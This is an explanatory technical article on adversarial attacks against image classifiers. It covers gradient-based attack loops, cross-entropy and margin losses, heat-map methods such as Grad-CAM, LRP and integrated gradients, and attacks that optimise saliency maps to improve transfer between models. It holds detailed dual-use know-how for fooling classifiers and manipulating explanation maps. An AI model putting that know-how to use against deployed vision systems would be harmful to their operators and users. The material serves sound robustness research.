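# Saliency-based objectives for adversarial attacks on image classifiers

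## Cross-entropy attacks, heat maps and attack settings

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label, such as "salamander". An adversarial attack alters the pixels slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Attackers usually find the alteration by optimisation, changing the pixels to increase a measure of how badly the classifier does on the image. The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss, which developers reduce when they train the classifier.

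Saliency-based attacks replace the cross-entropy loss with a different objective and can leave the rest of the attack unchanged. The objective may come from a heat map, from features inside the network weighted by their importance, or from the attention weights of a vision transformer. A heat map scores how much each pixel or region contributes to the classifier's output for a class.

### The perturbation budget

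Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. They moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. In symbols, with $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier, an adversarial example $x'$ satisfies

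$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon .$$

The changes allowed by the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ depend on how distance is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common measures: the number of pixels that differ ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single value ($L_\infty$). They concede that none of these matches human perception exactly.

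Work on transfer between models mostly uses $L_\infty$. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks and built a common test for them, with a budget of 16/255 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the same maximum in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, arguing that people perceive such a change as slight noise or not at all.

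### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each class $i$ the classifier computes a raw score $z_i$, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class:

$$J(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

The loss is about 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and about 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1. An attacker can raise it by lowering the correct logit or raising any of the others. The derivative of $J$ with respect to a wrong logit $z_i$ is $p_i$, so the gradient mostly raises the logits of wrong classes that already have relatively high probability.

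A margin loss uses only two logits, the correct one and its strongest rival:

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

A margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier gets the image wrong, whereas cross-entropy has no such threshold. Both are classification losses, which the attacker can compute from the classifier's outputs alone.

The choice between them can matter. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits, in attacks that steered each image to a chosen wrong class while keeping the change small. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, but in their average case it needed an $L_2$ change of 4.35, against 3.47 for a margin loss on the logits. They attribute the gap to a constant that weighs the size of the change against the loss. The constant must be very large for the search to get moving near the original image, but the same value makes the search too greedy further out.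 An attack with a fixed budget has no such constant, so this problem does not directly apply to the attacks below.

### The attack loop

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big) .$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one component per pixel value, and the sign of each component gives the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every value in that direction by the full budget.

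Such tiny changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.

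FGSM would be the best possible step if the loss rose in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget. It generally does not, so Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. Their version, now usually called iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), runs as follows:

1. Feed the current image to the classifier and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate, that is, work backwards through the network's layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
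3. Move each value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid range of pixel values, and return to step 1.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x .$$

Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel value reaches the limit of the perturbation budget only if every step moves it in the same direction.

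Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) identifies two differences: PGD starts from a random position within the budget instead of from the original image, and its step size can be chosen freely, which makes the clipping in step 4 necessary.

The random start lets researchers repeat the attack on one image from different points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did this from 100,000 starting points for each of several small images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does. This conjecture covers only the cross-entropy loss on the network under attack, so it leaves open whether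 the same image would fool a different network.

The last standard ingredient is momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum of past gradients and step along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) .$$

The division puts gradients from different steps, which vary considerably in size, on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how slowly the influence of earlier gradients decays. With $\mu = 0$, the method is the same as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues named the method MI-FGSM and used it to win both attack competitions at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017.

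In all these formulas, $J$ appears only inside the gradient. An attacker can replace it with any other scalar $L(x)$ that has a usable gradient with respect to the pixels, and leave the steps, clipping and momentum unchanged. Wang and colleagues sort transfer attacks into six classes and put attacks that replace the loss in a class called "advanced objective functions", which they test with MI-FGSM as the default loop. Using a heat map in $L(x)$ can complicate the attack, because many heat maps are built from gradients and the loop then has to differentiate a derivative.

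### White-box, query and transfer attacks

Which of these attacks someone can run depends on what they know about the victim model, the one they want to fool. In a white-box attack, they have the victim model, including its weights, and run the loop on it directly.

An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights can use a query attack, which sends images to the model and uses its outputs to guide the search. These outputs may be scores for each class or just the final label. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, objected that query attacks needed so many images that the model's owner could easily detect them.

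A transfer attack avoids the queries by running the loop on a surrogate model that the attacker can inspect. The attacker then gives the finished image to the victim model, hoping it will misclassify the image too. Researchers score all of these attacks by success rate, the share of adversarial images that the model being evaluated misclassifies.

The gap between white-box and transfer results is large. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and measured these success rates, in per cent:

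| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |

Increasing the number of steps from one to ten doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on every other model. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in 2017. Their I-FGSM images made on Inception-v3 fooled the closely related Inception-v4 22.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. They compare this to overfitting, explaining that greedy steps lead to local maxima of the loss that are specific to the surrogate, and that momentum moves the image past some of them.

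An adversarially trained model is more robust because it has seen adversarial images during training. Its figures in the table barely change between attacks, and a good part of that 40% is probably images the model would have misclassified without an attack.

In the white-box column, cross-entropy already fools ResNet-50 on 99.9% of the images, so a new objective can gain almost nothing against an ordinary, undefended network. In transfer to the transformer, cross-entropy fails on more than 85% of the images, which leaves room for a different objective to help.

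Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label $y^*$, so its loop steps down the gradient of $J(x, y^*)$ instead of up the gradient of $J(x,y)$. Kurakin and colleagues introduced a targeted variant because untargeted errors on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, can be trivial, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Their target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted transfer attacks and ten for untargeted ones.

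### How the main heat maps work

A heat map is specific to one image and one class $c$. Papers also call it a saliency map, an attribution map or a relevance map. We write $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$.

The oldest of the methods here is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels and kept, for each pixel $(i,j)$, the largest absolute value over the colour channels $k$:

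$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right| .$$

A high value in the heat map marks a pixel where a small change would change the logit a lot. FGSM also runs a backward pass to the pixels, but it starts from the loss instead of a single logit. It then uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, while the heat map shows the magnitude.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel value by its derivative and keeps the sign:

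$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} .$$

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain why the gradient is multiplied by the input, using a linear model of two investments in which future capital is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient makes the second investment look about ten times as important. But for someone who has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 100. The gradient alone measures the effect of a tiny change in each input, while the product measures how much each input has contributed compared with its absence.

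Both methods can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually a black image, to the actual image:

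$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + s\,(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, ds ,$$

where $F$ is the network's output for the class. In the example the average gradient is one half, the distance is 2, and the input gets its full credit of 1. The scores over all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. The price is computing time, since the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations, and an attacker who builds a loss on it pays that price at every step of the loop.

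Grad-CAM works inside the network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern such as an object part. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the logit over its $N$ cells, and add the maps up:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big) .$$

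The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. The resulting map is coarse. On the VGG networks, it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering about 16 by 16 pixels. But it separates classes well. For example, in a photograph with a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) hands the output score back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score itself as the relevance of the output. Each neuron $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

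$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k .$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. If a neuron with relevance 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that for networks whose only non-linearity is ReLU, a common form of this rule equals gradient times input, so papers can use different names for the same heat map.

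Plain LRP has a weakness when an image contains several objects. It follows only the chosen class back through the network, and a region that raises every class's score lights up as strongly as one that sets the chosen class apart. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, therefore changed the starting values. Their method, SGLRP, begins with the gradient of the softmax probability $p_t$ of the target class:

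$$R_t = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\, p_n \quad \text{for every other class } n .$$

If the network gives 0.6 to "zebra", 0.3 to "elephant" and 0.1 to everything else, the starting values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. They sum to zero, and "elephant" has the largest negative value because it is the main competitor. Iwana and colleagues pass these values back with a version of LRP that counts only positive weights in the hidden layers, then set any remaining negative values at the pixels to zero. On photographs with zebras and other animals, their maps isolate the zebras, whereas plain LRP also marks the other animals and much of the background. The method does poorly when the object fills the whole picture or takes up very little of it.

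SGLRP's starting values shrink towards zero as $p_t$ approaches 1, and the whole map shrinks with them. The overall strength of an SGLRP map therefore depends on the classifier's confidence as well as on where the evidence lies.

There is no ground truth for checking any of these heat maps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of would distinguish a bad heat-map method from a badly behaved network, or from the side effects of editing the image for the test. An attacker who optimises a heat map is therefore optimising one method's estimate of what the network relies on.

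### Attention weights, and two meanings of "attention"

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for instance 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each as a vector called a token. In every layer, each token $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}},$$

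where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The layer then updates token $i$ with the average of all the value vectors, weighted by $a_{ij}$. Several such sets of weights, called heads, work side by side in each layer. The weights are a working part of the network, which computes them for every image whether or not anyone wants an explanation, and they refer to no particular class. A heat map is something an observer computes afterwards, for a class of the observer's choosing.

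Papers use the word "attention" for both heat maps and attention weights, so a title containing it can refer to either kind of attack. Chen and colleagues call their method Attack on Attention and relate the term to the attention mechanism of language models, but they attack an SGLRP heat map on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG19, which have no attention weights.

### Why a heat map might be a better target

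Chen and colleagues found that heat maps of the same photographs looked alike on VGG19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet121, three networks with quite different architectures. They reasoned that if different networks rely on similar regions of an image, an attack that draws one network away from those regions might do the same to others, including networks the attacker has never seen. To build such an attack, they changed the loss but kept the iterative search.

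Cross-entropy attacks also have an explanation of this kind. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to the similar decision boundaries that different models learn around an image, and a loss on the outputs pushes the image directly toward those boundaries. Heat maps that are similar across networks would therefore give an advantage only if they captured something shared that the gradient of cross-entropy misses or follows less reliably, even though the attacker computes both from the same surrogate, often with much the same backward pass.

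## When a heat-map loss differs from a classification loss

A heat-map loss can help an attacker only if its gradient changes the pixels differently from the gradient of a classification loss. For several common maps it does not, so the attacker does more computation for the same step.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is $J = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$, and the term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ for the correct class only. So

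$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the gradient is $(-0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$. The entries always sum to zero.

The chain rule carries this back to the pixels. With $\nabla z_i$ for the gradient of logit $i$ with respect to the pixels,

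$$\nabla_x J = (1 - p_y) \sum_{i \neq y} q_i\, \nabla (z_i - z_y), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y} .$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to 1, so the cross-entropy gradient is $1 - p_y$ times a weighted average of the gradients of the margins to all the rival classes. When one rival class has nearly all the remaining probability, cross-entropy and a margin loss push the pixels in nearly the same direction.

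The factor $1 - p_y$ shrinks the gradient on confident predictions. If the correct class has only one serious rival, the factor is about 0.007 when it leads by 5 logits, 0.00005 at 10 logits, and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at 20. This shrinkage hurts an attack that steps along the sign of the gradient only because of rounding, since the sign discards the gradient's length. At a lead of 18 logits, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so the downward push on the correct logit disappears while a tiny upward push on the rival remains. Smaller products can underflow to zero, and a pixel with zero gradient does not change.

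Zero gradients can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD against a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack was ineffective because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made the attack work.

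In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed the numerical error more generally, covering untargeted and targeted attacks before and after success. They bound the relative error by the largest possible rounding error divided by the size of the gradient's main term. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, that term contains the factor $1 - p_y$, so the bound rises with the classifier's confidence. In a targeted attack, the bound rises in the same way after success, once the model confidently predicts the target class.

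The remedy multiplies the logits by a factor $c$ before the softmax. The main term is then proportional to $c\,(1 - p_y^c)$, where $p_y^c$ is the correct class's probability after the rescaling. The first factor is small when $c$ is small, and the second is small when $c$ is large, so the term is largest at a value in between, which the attack recomputes at every step.

Yu and colleagues compared the losses in 100-step PGD attacks on 15 defended CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of 8/255. On 14 of them, the rescaled loss lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points more than plain cross-entropy did. On the other, the model from Croce and Hein's demonstration, accuracy under attack was 79.1% with cross-entropy and 40.1% with either the rescaled loss or an ordinary margin loss.

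Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for the 39-point collapse but less so for the gains of two or three points, because rescaling also changes the weights $q_i$ and therefore the direction of the step.

Saturation is a poor reason to switch to heat maps, since rescaling or a margin loss fixes it with almost no extra work. Some heat maps have the same problem. SGLRP maps, for example, fade on confident predictions, though a map that starts from the logit avoids this.

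### Maps that add up to the logit

Many heat-map methods, including integrated gradients, have the completeness property, meaning their scores add up to the classifier's output or to its change from a baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation achieves this by conserving relevance from layer to layer.

For gradient times input, completeness follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Take a ReLU network without biases, the constants that layers usually add to their weighted sums. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum, and ReLU preserves the doubling, so the logit doubles as well. In general $z(kx) = k\,z(x)$ for any $k > 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

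$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = z(x) .$$

The left side is the signed sum of the heat map. An attacker who lowers this sum lowers the logit, and the two have the same gradient at every step.

Real networks have biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the logit of such a network is the signed sum of the map plus a contribution from the biases. They count the running averages of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, as biases, and found that these are often much larger than the explicit ones.

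The map's signed sum can be far from the logit $z$, but the two have the same gradient almost everywhere. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so in a small region around almost any image, $z = g \cdot x + c$ with constant $g$ and $c$. The signed sum in that region is $g \cdot x$, so both have gradient $g$.

Integrated gradients gives the same result without any condition on biases, because its signed sum is $F(x) - F(\bar{x})$ and the baseline $\bar{x}$ does not change during the attack. If $F$ is the logit, the signed sum has the same gradient as the logit, so the attacker computes many gradients to get one that could be computed directly. If $F$ is the softmax probability $p_y$, lowering the signed sum moves the image in the same direction as raising the cross-entropy $J$, because $\nabla p_y = -p_y \nabla J$. The two gradients differ only in sign and length.

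Other maps are closely related to gradient times input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on a sufficiently smooth model, any map that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for linear models. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and write that gradient times input is complete only when the model is linear. But by Euler's theorem, it is also complete for every ReLU network without biases.

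Under a conserving rule, relevance propagation produces a heat map whose signed sum equals the total starting relevance. If the relevance starts at the logit, the sum is the logit again. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) starts it at 1 instead, so under such a rule the sum is 1 for every image and its gradient is zero. SGLRP's starting values sum to zero, which would fix the sum at zero. The losses of Chen and colleagues can use an SGLRP map only because the method removes negative scores at the end, and the sum of the remaining positive scores can change.

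The logit loss differs from cross-entropy because a pixel change that lowers all the logits equally advances an attack on the logit loss but leaves cross-entropy unchanged. However, an attacker can optimize the logit loss directly, without computing a heat map.

### What makes a heat-map loss different

Absolute values break the identity. As an illustration, take a classifier with two pixels $a$ and $b$ and the logit $z = 3a - 2b$, at $a = b = 1$. The gradient-times-input map is $(3, -2)$: pixel $a$ counts for the class and pixel $b$ against it. The signed sum is 1, which is the logit, and the absolute sum is 5. The attacker takes one sign step of 0.1 to reduce one of these sums:

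| | $a$ | $b$ | Logit (signed sum) | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Step against the signed sum | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Step against the absolute sum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The step that reduces the absolute sum lowers both pixels, $a$ and $b$. Lowering $b$ removes evidence against the class, which cancels most of the effect of lowering $a$. If a rival class had a constant logit of 0, the original class's logit would fall to that level after two steps with the signed loss, but only after ten with the absolute loss.

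In this toy case, taking absolute values changes the direction of the step and makes the heat-map loss less effective than the classification loss on the surrogate. This disadvantage may not carry over to the victim in a transfer attack, because the surrogate's logit is only a proxy for the victim's.

Srinivas and Fleuret list taking absolute values, along with rescaling, among the standard steps for displaying a map. Taking absolute values also changes what the map measures. SmoothGrad, for example, averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of their absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

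Normalising a map by dividing it by its largest score preserves only the proportions between pixel scores. In the example, the normalised map stays at $(1, -2/3)$ when both pixels fall to 0.9, although the logit drops. In any ReLU network without biases, fading the whole image towards black likewise scales the logits and the map together, so the normalised map does not change. Some changes that a logit loss rewards therefore have no effect on a loss computed from the normalised map.

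A loss that compares the heat maps of two classes can be equivalent to the margin loss. The difference between the signed sums for the correct class and its strongest rival is $z_y - z_i$, so reducing it is the same as raising the margin loss. If both sums are positive, using the logarithm of their ratio instead gives the gradient $\nabla z_y / z_y - \nabla z_i / z_i$, which contains the same two logit gradients as the margin but divides each by its logit. The comparison differs more from a classification loss when the sums use absolute values or only positive scores, as in the losses of Chen and colleagues.

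The position of the map's high scores can change almost independently of the output. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that the heat map $h$ matched a chosen target map $h^t$ while the network's output $g$ stayed nearly constant. They minimised

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the output has to stay put. On VGG-16 they did this for 100 images with each of six heat-map methods, for instance giving a photograph of a dog the heat map of a cat. The perturbations were hardly visible, every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

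A loss on the heat map's position thus contains information that the logit lacks. But the result also means that an attacker can fully succeed in moving the map without changing the label, so the loss may also need a classification term.

### Second derivatives

If a map is itself made of gradients, the attack loop has to differentiate a second time. For gradient times input, write $R_i = x_i g_i$ with $g_i = \partial z / \partial x_i$. A loss $L$ on this map has the gradient

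$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial R_j}\, g_j + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial R_i}\, x_i H_{ij}, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j} .$$

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear region, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere. For a plain input-gradient map, which lacks the factor $x_i$, the gradient of the heat-map loss is therefore also zero almost everywhere, and the attack has no direction to follow. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) and Dombrowski and colleagues both encountered this problem.

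Gradient times input keeps the first term, but this term can be of little use. For the absolute sum, it is $|g_j|$ times the sign of $x_j$, so only the sign of $x_j$ is left after the attack takes the sign. If all pixel values are positive, the step darkens every pixel that affects the logit, regardless of what the network has learned about it, as happened to $a$ and $b$ in the example. Anything specific to the network would have to come from the second derivatives.

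The map changes in jumps as the image crosses the borders between linear regions. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) represents these jumps by treating the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, found corresponding jumps in losses that contain input gradients, and argued that they do little harm in training because each step averages over a batch of images. An attacker usually optimises one image at a time, so this argument does not carry over to attacks.

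The usual way round is to replace ReLU with a smooth function during the attack. Softplus,

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log (1 + e^{\beta u}),$$

approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its second derivative is a bump of height $\beta/4$ and width of about $1/\beta$ around zero. A small $\beta$ spreads the curvature out so that the attack can use it, but the smoothed network then differs more from the real one. A large $\beta$ stays close to the real network and squeezes the curvature back towards the spike.

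*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) already used softplus to compute the gradients of such attacks, and found that the resulting images also worked on the original ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 over the course of each run, which gave slightly better results than a fixed value. DenseNet needed a range of 30 to 300, because at lower values the smoothed network's map no longer resembled the original network's map.

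Two other papers use variants of the same idea. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* smooths only the derivative of ReLU in the backward pass. In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) estimate the Hessian of a network blurred with Gaussian noise, using only ordinary gradients of the unmodified ReLU network. They developed the method to study interactions between features, not for attacks.

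Relevance propagation is another option because its rules divide relevance according to the activations, which vary with the image even inside a linear region. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the rules they used do not explicitly depend on the second derivative of ReLU, and raising $\beta$ gradually gave them no speed-up with these rules.

The plain layer-wise relevance propagation rule matches gradient times input in ReLU networks, so it also lacks curvature. Rules that count only positive weights avoid this problem because the sum they divide by no longer cancels against the neuron's activation. SGLRP uses such a rule in its hidden layers, so Chen and colleagues can differentiate their map without smoothing the network.

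### Computing cost per step

A loss on a gradient map takes about four passes per step: one forward, one backward to produce the map, and one backward through each of those two computations. This is roughly twice the computation of the usual two-pass step, or three times if the loss compares the maps of two classes. The software computes only the product of the Hessian with one vector, so it never builds the full Hessian, which would have about 23 billion entries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

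General estimates of the compute needed for that product are higher. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) puts it at three times that of one gradient in language models, but this includes gradients for the weights, which an attacker does not need. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 12 times that of evaluating the function once. Relevance propagation needs about as many passes as a gradient map, though each type of layer requires its own code.

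Integrated gradients takes far more computation. Each of its 20 to 300 gradients needs the second differentiation, so a step takes roughly 40 to 600 times as much computation as a cross-entropy step. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, cite a case in which using integrated gradients in the loss made training take thirty times as long. They also proved that in networks without biases, gradient times input equals integrated gradients from a black baseline, so a single gradient is enough. Removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in their tests, and an attacker who trains their own surrogate could also remove them.

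## Losses computed on the whole heat map

The idea of attacking a heat map came from the observation that when an ordinary attack succeeds, the map usually changes too. In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018) took the 38,245 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 classified correctly and moved each one by a single gradient step towards the network's least likely class. The step changed the predicted label of 74.1% of them.

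They then compared each image's Grad-CAM maps from before and after the step, keeping only the highest-scoring cells of each 8-by-8 grid. They measured overlap as the number of cells kept in both maps divided by the number kept in at least one. With five cells per map, the overlap averaged 0.39 for images whose label had changed and 0.57 for the rest. With 30 cells, the averages were 0.68 and 0.81. LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model around it, gave lower overlaps, but the overlap was again lower for images whose label had changed.

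On the images that changed label, the overlap between the maps fell from 0.45 after one step to 0.28 after two and 0.21 after three, while the success rate rose from 74.1% to 96.8% and then 98.1%. The third step still shifted the maps noticeably but changed few additional labels. Rewarding an attack for moving the map may therefore add little to its success rate, at least in the white-box setting, where an ordinary attack already succeeds on nearly every image.

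### Adding the map's change to a classification loss

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted a defence, and trained networks to keep the map in place under attack. In an appendix they turned the idea round and proposed A³Attack, which adds a heat-map term to whatever loss an existing attack uses. For the attack that aims at the least likely class $y_{LL}$, the attacker minimises

$$J(x', y_{LL}) - \sigma\, \| \mathrm{Att}(x) - g(x') \|_1 .$$

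Here $g(x')$ is the Grad-CAM map of the altered image. $\mathrm{Att}(x)$ is 1 where the clean image's map exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, so it marks the area that mattered in the clean image. Lowering the first term makes the network more confident in the wrong class, and lowering the second pushes the map away from the original area. The weight $\sigma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

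Wu and colleagues tested the loss on the same 38,245 images, with $\sigma = 10$, three iterations and an $\epsilon$ of 4/255. The least-likely-class attack left 3.8% of the images correctly classified, and adding the heat-map term reduced this to 3.3%, a difference of about 190 images. The term had a larger effect on FGSM, the weaker attack, where it reduced accuracy from 13.6% to 10.8%, a difference of about 1,070 images. They called the result preliminary and didn't test whether the images would fool a different network.

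In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) aimed to make attacks transfer better. They argued that ordinary attacks transfer badly because they overfit the surrogate, and that an attack should instead corrupt the features that many architectures are likely to use. Their attention-guided transfer attack (ATA) uses Grad-CAM to find those features.

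*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the formula. ATA can take a Grad-CAM map $H_\ell$ from any hidden layer $\ell$, not just the last convolutional one, and the attacker maximises

$$J(x', y) + \lambda \sum_\ell \| H_\ell(x') - H_\ell(x) \|^2 .$$

Three properties of this loss follow from the formula.

- At the clean image the two maps are identical, so the heat-map term has a gradient of zero. Without a random start, the first step therefore follows cross-entropy alone.
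- The square favours large changes in a few cells. Changing one cell by 4 adds 16 to the term, while changing four cells by 1 adds only 4. Under the absolute difference in A³Attack, both would count the same.
- The term rewards any change. A cell that rises from 5 to 8 earns as much as one that falls from 5 to 2, although the first change means more evidence for the correct class. Only the cross-entropy term favours the second.

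ATA is therefore better described as a regularised cross-entropy attack than as a replacement for cross-entropy. Wu, Su and colleagues reported that it beat the best attacks of the time in both white-box and black-box settings. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, however, it ranked near the bottom of the attacks that change the loss.

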